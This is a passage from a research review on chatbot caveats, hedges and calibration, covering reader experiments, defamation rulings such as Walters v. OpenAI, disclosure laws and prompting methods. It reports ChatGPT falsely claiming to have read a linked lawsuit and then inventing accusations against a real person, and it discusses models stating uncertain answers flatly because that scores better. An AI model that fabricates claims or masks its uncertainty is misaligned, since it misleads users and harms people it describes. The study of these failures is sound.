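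Some results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues support this explanation. They asked models about each option of a multiple-choice question separately and measured confidence in several ways. For base models, the average calibration gap was about 10 points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of the word "true", and about 34 points when the models described their confidence in words. Post-training and the chat format raised the gap for described confidence to about 50 points, so roughly two thirds of it was present in the base models. That share is uncertain, because base models follow instructions poorly and the researchers had to assign a number to each description. Still, it suggests that preference training worsens an existing problem instead of creating it.

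Imitation of human text explains the differences between models less well. Developers pretrain their models on broadly similar text, yet *Curbside Chatbots* found that the models' rates of capacity disclaimers differ widely. Imitation also wouldn't explain why GPT-3 used more hedges than boosters before RLHF and fewer afterwards. Training choices after pretraining seem the likelier cause of both the differences between models and the change in GPT-3.

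Models can produce caveats without a system prompt, though system prompts certainly contribute in some apps. *Curbside Chatbots* gave its models no system prompt, and most of their answers still recommended a professional. The chat format doesn't account for most of the overconfidence, since the post-trained models were already poorly calibrated without it.

A more serious rival explanation is that models sound too sure because they can't distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones. In that case, training could reward honest hedging and still fail. Yona and colleagues point to attempts to train models to "confess" their faults, in which the models learned to report deliberate violations of safety rules but not invented facts. The researchers' explanation is that a model can't report an error it has no internal sign of.

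This sets a limit on how informative hedges can be, but current hedges fall well short of it. As the previous section described, scores extracted from models separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better than unprompted hedges do. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) also found that when GPT-4 assessed whether political statements were true, the assertiveness of its explanations, as scored by GPT-4o, was only weakly related to its internal certainty, so some of the model's information about its own doubt didn't reach the reader.

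Limited self-knowledge and a reward for confidence can also reinforce each other. Under the invented scheme with its full penalties, half of a model's medical answers might have a 5% chance of being wrong and the other half a 65% chance. If the model could tell the two groups apart, it would score best by stating the first group flatly and hedging the second. If it couldn't, every answer would seem to have a 35% chance of being wrong. Hedging scores better only when that chance is above 50%, so the model would state every answer flatly and add the same caveat to each.

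## How do readers take a caveat on a confident answer?

Readers seem to take little notice of general warnings about a chatbot. In most experiments, these warnings barely changed how much people trusted the text, while the way it was written had a clear effect. People follow an answer less often when it opens with "I'm not sure, but…". A fixed reminder to check the answer may also help, but the evidence is weaker and depends on the task.

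### General warnings and trust

Metzger and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing a caveat on a confident answer. In an online experiment with 594 people, they varied both the warning and the chatbot's tone. Telling people that the chatbot might give wrong information didn't change how much they trusted it, but an authoritative style raised their trust. If the same holds for the ibuprofen reply, the flat statement "The adult dose is 400 mg" will influence a reader more than the caveat "AI responses may include mistakes."

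Researchers in Germany got a similar result in an experiment they ran in October 2023 and published in 2026. They asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then showed them a finished chatbot conversation about it. One group also read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. That group rated the chatbot as slightly less trustworthy and its information as slightly less credible, by about 0.14 and 0.12 standard deviations, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment had a 92% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so the warning probably had no large effect, but it may have had a small one.

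People's trust was much more closely related to their existing attitudes to chatbots than to the warning. Everything the chatbot wrote in this experiment was correct, so the result doesn't show whether such a warning protects people from wrong answers.

Henestrosa (2025), in *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, describes three experiments in which people read a short text about AI and then an article with an AI byline. Some versions of the first text only explained what AI writing tools are, while others also described their strengths or their limitations. In the first experiment, with 341 German speakers, people who had read about the strengths and people who had read about the limitations found the article about equally credible. The article's style made much more difference. A neutral version scored almost a full point higher on a seven-point scale than one with words such as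 "terrifying" and "shocking". The two later experiments, with 409 and 512 people, also found no clear effect of the limitations text on credibility.

General warnings may have so little effect partly because most people already believe that chatbots make mistakes, as the first section noted. Someone can accept this and still have no reason to think that a particular answer is wrong.

### Reminders to check

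People can rate an answer as trustworthy and still check it, so ratings of trust may miss a change in behaviour. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) studied what people did with a chatbot's advice. They gave 400 Americans two logic questions from the law school admission test, and two sets of photographs of a jar of chickpeas or jellybeans to count by eye. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time. One group saw the same reminder with every piece of advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

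A useful reminder should make people more selective, not just more cautious. To measure selectivity, the researchers looked at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer, and divided the rate at which people adopted helpful advice by the rate at which they adopted unhelpful advice. If people adopt 60% of the helpful advice and 40% of the unhelpful advice, the ratio is 1.5. A reminder that halved both rates would make people more cautious without changing the ratio.

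On the logic questions, the ratio was higher with the reminder than without it (p = .04). This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared three interventions with plain advice and didn't correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction would require a p-value below .017. The reminder also had no significant effect on how many final answers were right.

When people estimated the number of jellybeans in a jar, the reminder made them move their estimates less towards the advice, but it didn't make them more selective about which advice they followed. This may be because a reader can check a logical argument by going back to the question, but can't count jellybeans hidden in the middle of a jar. If so, a reminder to verify would help only readers who have some way of verifying. Someone asking about ibuprofen can look at the packet, but someone asking whether a rash is serious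 may have nothing to check the answer against.

The other two interventions were more elaborate. One highlighted the words that GPT-4o had given a low probability, and the other removed the final answer from the advice so that people had to work it out. On the logic questions, both made people better at rejecting wrong advice, but neither significantly raised the ratio. Bo and colleagues suggest that a fixed message may work better than these more elaborate methods. The experiment doesn't establish this, because one method can easily produce a significant result and another fail to when the two work about equally well.

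Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested a similar reminder in a Canadian university database course in spring 2024. In the study, 199 students answered a difficult question on their own and could then revise their answer with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a warning to check them. The tutor often gave poor help with this question, and students lost a tenth of the available mark on average after revising. Those who saw the warnings lost 0.05 of a mark and the others lost 0.14, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = .06).

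The two groups' ratings of the tutor did not differ significantly, so if the warnings did protect students' marks, a questionnaire about trust would not have shown it. But the trial can't fully separate the effect of the warning from that of the rest of the reply, because the researchers produced the warnings by adding an instruction to the tutor's system prompt, which may also have changed how the tutor worded its explanations. In the experiment with the logic questions, by contrast, the advice was identical with and without the reminder.

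After using the tutor, the students' confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale, even though their marks fell and half of the conversations included warnings. In their comments, students said they would prefer reliable answers, or at least easier ways to check them, such as references to the course material. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility.

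A medical disclaimer has the more specific purpose of sending people to a professional, and some evidence suggests that it can. Bickmore and colleagues (2021) found that people who heard a spoken disclaimer from an automated assistant were more likely to say they would ask a professional. This could be useful even if the disclaimer didn't change anyone's opinion of the answer. But people don't always do what they say they will, so the result doesn't show that more of them would have contacted a doctor.

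### Hedges in the answer itself

Hedges have a clearer effect than general warnings. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people in the United States answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

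One group saw plain answers, which began with "Yes" or "No". For the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge instead. The hedges were personal for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

| AI answers shown | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All plain | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with a personal hedge | 74.8% | 72.8% |
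| Half with an impersonal hedge | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| None | 58.4% | 74.2% |

People who saw personal hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw only plain answers, and more of their own answers were correct. Both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the results don't show that only personal hedges work.

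The hedges also led people to search the internet themselves. In the group with personal hedges, people reported doing so for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. But the group without AI answers had the highest accuracy, so hedging reduced but did not eliminate the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time.

Unlike a boilerplate caveat, these hedges replaced the firm answer. This difference probably matters, because a reader who saw "I'm not sure, but it seems…" had no confident claim to set against the doubt. The experiment therefore supports weakening the claim itself, but provides little evidence about adding a caution next to an unchanged claim.

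Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) instead matched the wording to the model's confidence. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations reflected the models' internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

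### The cost of doubting right answers

A warning can also make people doubt things that are true. Clayton and colleagues (2020) tested warnings on news headlines like those on social media. A general warning about misleading information made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. Attaching "Disputed" or "Rated false" tags to particular false headlines lowered belief in those headlines and did not affect belief in the others.

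Caveats are harder to place accurately on chatbot answers than on headlines. The researchers knew which headlines were false and could tag only those, but a model that hedges its own answers often can't identify the wrong ones. It will hedge some correct answers too, and readers may then reject them.

The medical experiment gives a rough idea of this downside. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues compared people's accuracy on hedged and plain answers within each group, separately for right and wrong AI answers.

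| Type of hedge | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 92.2% plain, 89.2% hedged | 43.6% plain, 52.0% hedged |
| Impersonal | 94.8% plain, 83.1% hedged | 32.8% plain, 48.0% hedged |

A personal hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If p is the chance that an answer is wrong, hedging it improves the reader's accuracy on average when

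8.4p > 3.0(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 26%. For the impersonal hedge, the same calculation gives about 43%.

At the experiment's error rate of 50%, even randomly placed hedges help. At an error rate of 10%, adding a personal hedge to every answer would lower people's accuracy by about 1.9 points, because they would reject more right answers than wrong ones. These figures are uncertain, since the overall difference in accuracy between hedged and plain answers was not significant in either group. They also weight all mistakes equally. If following a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a dangerous dose, a hedge could be worthwhile at a much lower chance of error.

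The break-even point also shows why it matters whether a caveat carries information about the particular answer. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and its hedges have a likelihood ratio of 3. A hedged answer then has a 25% chance of being wrong, which is close to the point where a personal hedge starts to help. The unprompted hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* had a ratio of only about 2.2, which would give a hedged answer about a 20% chance of being wrong. The hedge would then slightly reduce the reader's accuracy.

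### Do readers notice a contradiction?

None of these experiments asked people whether a warning and an answer seemed to contradict each other. But when 16 people thought aloud while answering factual questions with ChatGPT, some took inconsistencies within a response as a sign that it was unreliable.

Readers may not see a stock caveat as inconsistent with the answer. As the second section explained, "I'm not a doctor" doesn't conflict with a firmly stated dose, so readers who pass over it may be interpreting it correctly. "I may be wrong about the dose" does conflict with one, and readers may well react to that as they do to other inconsistencies.

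Researchers could test this by showing three groups of readers the same confidently stated dose, with no caveat, with "I'm not a doctor", or with "I may be wrong about the dose". A fourth group could see the dose worded tentatively. All four would say whether the reply contradicted itself, how likely the dose was to be right, and whether they would check it before taking the tablet. If only the tentative wording changed whether readers would check, the contradictory caveat would be as ineffective as the general one. If the caveat about the dose worked as well as the tentative wording, the contradiction would be only a fault of style, because readers would still take the warning into account.

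### Do people stop noticing warnings?

A common explanation for the weak effect of warnings is *habituation*, or reacting less to something after repeated exposure. Someone who has seen "ChatGPT can make mistakes" under hundreds of conversations may no longer read it. Related terms are "banner blindness", ignoring parts of a page that usually hold advertisements or notices, and "alarm fatigue", ignoring alarms after many false ones.

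Readers may plausibly become habituated to repeated warnings, but experiments on chatbots have hardly tested this. To show habituation, researchers would have to expose people to the same warning many times and find that its effect declines. Bo and colleagues suggest that alarm fatigue might stop their reminder from working in long-term use, and suspect that such reminders work best on new or occasional users, but their participants saw the reminder only four times.

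Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports evidence of banner blindness, but the evidence is very thin. In Todkar's survey, 52 people each read about ten short texts on finance, medicine or AI. Each text had a disclaimer at the top, in small print at the end, in bold at the end, or not at all. For every text, people rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. For the texts on AI, the average was 3.11 with a disclaimer at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. Todkar interprets this as a sign that people familiar with AI treat warnings at the top as routine background.

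People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence as moderate (3.12), so the ratings probably measured something other than the disclaimer's effect. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect across all three subjects. The survey also didn't follow people's reactions over time, so even a reliable difference between positions would not have shown that repetition caused it.

Many people fail to take in a warning even the first time they see it, though a court may assume that a reasonable reader would. In the sunscreen experiment, 55% of participants failed a check on what they had read about the chatbot's data sources. In Henestrosa's third experiment, the researchers tested people straight after they read a text about AI. They excluded 154 people, almost a quarter of those who had passed the other checks, for failing to correctly identify what the text had mentioned.

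But inattention can't be the whole explanation, because warnings did little even for people who remembered them. When the German researchers repeated their sunscreen analysis without the people who had failed the check, the warning still had no significant effect. The three AI byline experiments included only people who had passed such checks, and the byline had little effect on how credible they found the articles.

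People may also ignore a warning because they have learned that it appears on good and bad answers alike. This looks just like habituation, since in both cases people react less over time. But while a brighter colour or a new phrase might regain the attention of someone who has stopped noticing the warning, it would not give someone who has read the warning and found it uninformative a reason to doubt the answer.

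An experiment could test whether people start ignoring a warning because they see it repeatedly or because they learn that it doesn't predict wrong answers. Researchers would give people a long series of answers and record how often they checked them. One group would see a warning on every answer, another mainly on wrong answers, and a third would see no warning. After each question, the researchers would tell people whether the answer had been right. If repetition alone were the problem, both warnings would lose their effect. If people were learning how well the warning predicted wrong answers, the warning on every answer would lose its effect while the other became more effective. The group without warnings would show how much checking declined because people were tired.

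Some participants in the existing experiments may already have been habituated to chatbot notices. About half of the participants in the logic-question test used chatbots at least once a week. If these regular users were already habituated, a single session would show a weak effect from the start and no further decline. Comparing them with new users would help test this, although the two groups also differ in other ways. The sunscreen experiment found that regular users tend to trust chatbots more.

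### Does admitting doubt make a model seem more honest?

A caveat could even make readers more likely to believe the rest of an answer, because people may think that a speaker who admits to possible mistakes is honest and careful. In the GPT-4 system card, a 2023 report on the model's risks, OpenAI noted that GPT-4 tended to hedge. It suggested, based on early studies, that this caution might lead users to trust the model and rely on it too much. Later experiments give only limited support to this suggestion.

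Todkar calls the effect a "transparency paradox", but the survey's evidence for it is a few written comments. One person wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. This shows that some readers can react this way, but not how many do. Todkar reports average trust for each subject but doesn't compare trust in texts with and without a disclaimer, so the survey doesn't show whether disclaimers raised trust.

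Better evidence comes from the third experiment with the AI byline. Its participants, 512 German-speaking adults, read an article by GPT-4 on social media and mental health. They then rated the credibility of the article and of its author, which the byline named as either an AI or a human with AI help. Averaging the published scores for these two bylines gives the following figures for the author:

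| What people read about AI beforehand | Credibility of the author (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2 |
| A basic explanation | 5.4 |
| Its strengths | 5.6 |
| Its limitations | 5.6 |
| Its strengths and limitations | 5.4 |

People who had read about AI's limitations rated the author as more credible than the other groups did on average (p = .010), but the admission of faults does not seem to explain the difference. Reading about AI's strengths raised the score just as much, and reading about both raised it less than reading about either one. If admitting faults made the author seem honest, the text that covered both should also have had a clear effect, and the text that only praised AI should not have.

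Another explanation Henestrosa offers is that any information about a technology may make it seem more credible, even information about its weaknesses, especially to people who know little about how it works. That fits the similar scores for strengths and limitations, but it doesn't explain why the text covering both had less effect. The scores may vary by chance. In the second experiment, which used American participants and an article about prejudice against fat people, reading about limitations lowered the author's credibility when the byline named only an AI (p = .038).

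As Henestrosa notes, an older study of an automated decision aid (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) found that people trusted the aid more and relied on it more when they were told why it might make mistakes, even when it didn't deserve this. Such an explanation is more specific than "AI can make mistakes", however. It may make people feel that they understand the system and can excuse its errors, which a stock warning is unlikely to do.

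The experiment on medical questions gives little support to the honesty effect. The hedges did not significantly change how able, well-meaning or honest people thought the system was. Personal hedges made people less willing to use it, with an average willingness score of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for plain answers. One participant found the system so non-committal that they felt they couldn't trust it.

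If a model hedges some of its answers, people may also conclude that the unhedged ones are certain. People agreed with 79.5% of the unhedged answers in the group that saw personal hedges, 84.7% in the group that saw impersonal hedges, and 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges. Agreement was not consistently higher in the groups that saw hedges, though the researchers did not test these differences directly. In the headline experiment, tags on some headlines also did not make the untagged ones seem more accurate.

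Most of these readers took the hedges at face value. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges when and why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of these, 102 thought it had trouble with the particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Only a few suspected that the system was trying to appear thoughtful, protect its reputation or avoid liability, or that its makers required it to add a caveat to medical advice.

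Most participants in this experiment were mistaken, because the researchers had placed the hedges at random. Readers could make the same mistake with a real chatbot whose hedges depend on the topic. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but it seems that the adult dose is 400 mg" will probably assume that the model had difficulty with the dose, even if it adds those words to every answer about medicines.

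## What weight do courts and regulators give to caveats?

Courts have given chatbot warnings some weight, but no court seems to have treated a stock warning alone as a complete defence. OpenAI won the best-known case partly because of its warnings, but the reader also had other strong reasons to doubt the answer. Two German courts have ordered AI companies to stop repeating false statements even though users might know that AI makes mistakes. Lawmakers have mostly required notices that people are dealing with AI, and these notices don't indicate how reliable an answer is.

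### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of an American gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a new lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had sued the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl was on the group's board and had read its press release about the case. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then started a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a link.

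According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read the document, and suggested consulting a lawyer. When Riehl sent the link again, ChatGPT claimed to have read the complaint and described accusations of embezzlement against the group's unnamed treasurer. After he sent it a third time, ChatGPT named the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host and friend of Riehl's. Walters had never been the treasurer, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT invented one.

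Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the story was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation anyway.

Riehl had received a warning in OpenAI's terms of use that output might be incorrect and that he should check it. A notice below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional" answers.

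In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three independent reasons:

- **The answer was not defamatory.** A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader could take it as fact. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, with his experience and the warnings he had received, would not have believed the answer without trying to verify it. Riehl himself did not believe it either.
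- **OpenAI was not at fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the answer was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Cason counted the warnings among OpenAI's efforts to prevent harm from errors.
- **Walters could not recover damages.** He admitted that the answer had not harmed him, and he had never asked for a retraction.

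The ruling doesn't show that the stock warnings would have been enough on their own. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) quotes Cason as also relying on ChatGPT's statements that it could not open the link and had no information from the period when the lawsuit began. These cautions concerned the linked document and gave Riehl a specific reason to distrust any summary of it, so they were not boilerplate.

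ChatGPT then contradicted the first caution by claiming to have read the complaint. Riehl had a copy, so he could tell which statement to believe. A reader without one might have assumed the link had worked on the second attempt.

The earlier cases that OpenAI cited don't settle the matter either. In one, the disputed statement was itself worded equivocally, whereas ChatGPT's statement about Walters contained no hedge. In another, the publisher had disclaimed the accuracy of everything in a report, which is closer to a chatbot's notice.

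In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman points out that if such disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, this type of lawsuit is pointless. But he considers Walters's case so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance. In *AI one year on*, Tedone (2026) adds that as people come to trust AI more, courts may find it harder to assume that a reasonable user would doubt its answers.

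### Warnings in later American cases

Google has used a similar defence in Delaware, so far without success. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI tools invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault against him. Google argued that its warnings would have stopped any reasonable person from relying on the answers, and that they counted against a finding of malice.

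In July, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this early stage the court had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, and his complaint did not mention any warnings. The judge wanted evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were and whether the people who received the false answers had seen them. The warnings could still help Google once the court has that evidence.

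Two other differences from *Walters* could make the defence harder. Under Delaware law, Starbuck doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the false statements. He also says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the AI produced the answers he is suing over. If Google knew about a particular falsehood, a general warning about mistakes would be weaker evidence that it had acted responsibly.

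In another case against Google, customers believed the answer. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued in March 2025 after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that several customers cancelled their contracts because of the statement. Google therefore can't easily argue, as OpenAI did, that the reader didn't believe the output. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million, and a federal court returned the case to a Minnesota state court in January 2026.

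Other disputes ended or left court before a judge ruled on the warnings. Microsoft had a defamation case about its Bing search engine sent to arbitration in 2024, and Meta settled an earlier lawsuit by Starbuck in August 2025.

These cases also don't settle what happens when someone follows a chatbot's medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit by a man who says that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI's warnings protect it in that case. The warnings could matter more there than in a defamation case, because the man who was harmed could have read them, while someone defamed by a chatbot may never have used it.

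### The German rulings

A German court has counted a chatbot's apparent confidence against its maker. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop repeating a false claim by its chatbot, Grok, that the campaign group Campact received government money. xAI had offered no evidence that the claim was true. LG Hamburg (2025) rejected the idea that AI authorship alone would keep people from taking Grok's posts as factual. The court expected users to give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts.

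*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) summarises a May 2026 ruling by a Munich court on a Google AI Overview that had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is still responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone regarded them as unreliable and had to check every link.

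In its judgment, the court described the overview as containing no indication that it might be unreliable, so the court did not have to decide whether a visible notice would have changed the result. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, nevertheless reported that the court had found a disclaimer insufficient. The court's point about usefulness would still be a problem for a company that cited such a notice in its defense, because a company can't easily promote an answer as a way to save time and then argue that no sensible person would rely on it.

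Both orders were interim, and Google said it would appeal the Munich one. Neither court had to find the company at fault, because the orders only required it to stop repeating the statements. A warning that helps a company show it took reasonable care may therefore be less useful against such an order than against a claim for damages.

German courts also disagree about how people understand AI summaries. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the Munich ruling with a Berlin decision from four days later. The Berlin court held that users understand an AI summary as drawn from other websites and declined to treat it as the search company's own commercial statement. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it doesn't directly contradict the Munich ruling.

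### Securities law and boilerplate

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in securities law for decades. A company that publishes a profit forecast usually adds that actual results may differ. If the forecast proves wrong and investors sue, the court has to decide whether the warning protects the company.

Under the judge-made *bespeaks caution* doctrine, a forecast might not count as misleading if the same document adequately explains the risks. A federal appeals court applied the doctrine in 1993 to bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. It held that warnings must be "substantive and tailored to the specific future projections" investors challenge, and that a general risk statement is ordinarily not enough. The casino's warnings were sufficient because they described particular risks, including strong competition and the lack of any operating history.

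Congress created a similar safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. It protects a forecast if the company identifies it as one and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result. Separately, it protects a forecast if investors can't prove that the company knew it was false.

*Slayton v. American Express*, a 2010 appeals court decision, shows how the two protections differ. In May 2001 American Express said it expected losses on certain high-risk investments to be much lower for the rest of the year. Two months later it announced a further charge of $826 million. It had warned in its filing that the market for such investments might deteriorate and cause more losses. The court considered this warning close to boilerplate, partly because the company had kept the same wording after learning of new problems. American Express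 still won, because the investors had not adequately alleged that it knew the forecast was false.

Like the first section's test for boilerplate, the court's reasoning depends on whether a warning changes with the evidence. By this standard, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would almost certainly not be meaningful, though ChatGPT's statement that it could not open Riehl's link would come much closer.

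Even a specific warning would not protect most chatbot answers under these rules, which cover predictions and not statements of existing fact such as "The adult dose is 400 mg." Courts have also held that a company can't protect itself by warning that something might go wrong if it knows the problem has already occurred. A comparable rule for chatbots would help someone like Starbuck if he proved that Google knew about the false statements.

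The comparison is limited because securities law doesn't govern ordinary chatbot answers, and because a company making a forecast can study the risks and write a warning for that forecast. OpenAI's expert in *Walters* said it was not technically feasible for a developer to check the accuracy of each answer as the model produced it. A developer might still be able to vary its warnings from answer to answer, since confidence scores extracted from a model separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

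### Laws that require a notice

Some laws require companies to give a notice even when a particular answer is not doubtful. California's AB 3030 covers AI-written messages about a patient's health. Newer laws in New York and California cover companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support.

| Law | What people must be told | When |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, in force since January 2025 | That AI generated the message, and how to contact a person | At the start of a letter or email, and throughout an online chat |
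| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | That they are not communicating with a human | At the start, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | That the chatbot is AI | When a reasonable person could think it was human, with reminders at least every three hours for known minors |

The main argument for requiring a notice regardless of the model's confidence is that everyone gets the same basic information. Without one, a patient may assume that a doctor wrote a message. A regulator can also check for the notice without knowing the model's confidence or whether the answer was right. A law that required warnings only on doubtful answers would need an agreed way to measure doubt.

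The main objection to a fixed notice is that it can't vary with the reliability of the text. But AB 3030 exempts messages that a licensed health professional has read and reviewed. If clinics use this exemption consistently, patients can learn something useful from the notice, which is that no professional has checked the text.

Reminders can also have drawbacks. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper on companion chatbots by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that users generally know the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway, and that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. Their argument is about emotional harm rather than wrong answers, and they say more work is needed on when and how to give reminders.

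### What the companies say

Companies' terms of use make users responsible for checking answers. By June 2025, OpenAI told users in its terms not to treat output as their only source of facts and added, "You must evaluate Output for accuracy".

In 2025 MIT Technology Review asked companies about the decline in medical disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues had found. O'Donnell reported in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would say whether it had reduced them on purpose. OpenAI pointed to its terms, under which ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis and users are responsible for how they use it. Anthropic said that it trains Claude to be cautious about medical claims. In April 2026 Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions,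 and that its usage policy requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted content or decisions in diagnosis and patient care.

Liability is a plausible motive for warnings, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI listed protection from legal harm among the goals of its October 2025 Model Spec, and both OpenAI and Google have relied on warnings in court. However, using a warning as a defence doesn't show why the company wrote it. Companies also have a commercial reason to remove warnings. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told O'Donnell that dropping medical disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and so increases use.

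Many companies' models have almost stopped writing "I'm not a doctor", which would be surprising if the companies cared only about liability. One possible explanation is that a company can already cite its terms of use and the notice below the text box in court, so repeating a disclaimer in every answer might add little legal protection while annoying users. This would fit OpenAI's defence in *Walters*, but no company seems to have confirmed it.

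## What would make caveats informative?

A caveat can help readers pick out wrong answers only if the model has some internal sign of uncertainty and the caveat's wording reflects it. Researchers have made the wording match this uncertainty more closely by prompting, fine-tuning, altering the model's internal activity and rewriting finished answers. None of these methods can flag an error if the model has no internal sign of uncertainty about it. The most useful caveats identify the doubtful claim and include a way to check it.

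### Asking the model to hedge

The simplest remedy is to give the model an instruction about uncertainty. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and measured cMFG, a score for how closely wording matches intrinsic confidence. Without such an instruction, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Using the best of several short instructions for each set of questions raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62.

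In MetaFaith, another model writes a longer system prompt. The most effective version describes the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning it is good at sensing how sure it is, and gives examples of hedges. Another has the model reflect on its confidence before it answers. These prompts raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction, and accuracy stayed about the same.

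To find out which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers removed the description of self-awareness and kept the hedges. These are the average scores on PopQA, a difficult set of factual questions:

| Model | Short request to hedge | With examples of hedges | With examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
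| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The description helps, but at least half of each model's improvement comes from the part of the prompt that shows it how to hedge. No score in the table is higher than 0.75, which is what a model would score if it always sounded 50% sure, as an earlier section showed. These averages therefore can't show whether the models hedged the answers they were unsure of or just hedged more.

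Human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the short request 83% of the time. Both instructions asked for hedges, so the result suggests that people prefer some ways of hedging to others, even if raters dislike hedges in general. It doesn't show that people prefer hedged answers to plain ones.

AUROC measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model can't improve it by using the same hedge everywhere, so it is a stricter test. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on people's ratings of hedged sentences and used it to score how confident each answer sounded. They then calculated the AUROC of these scores on SimpleQA, a set of short but hard factual questions.

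| Model | AUROC without an instruction | AUROC when told to hedge if uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

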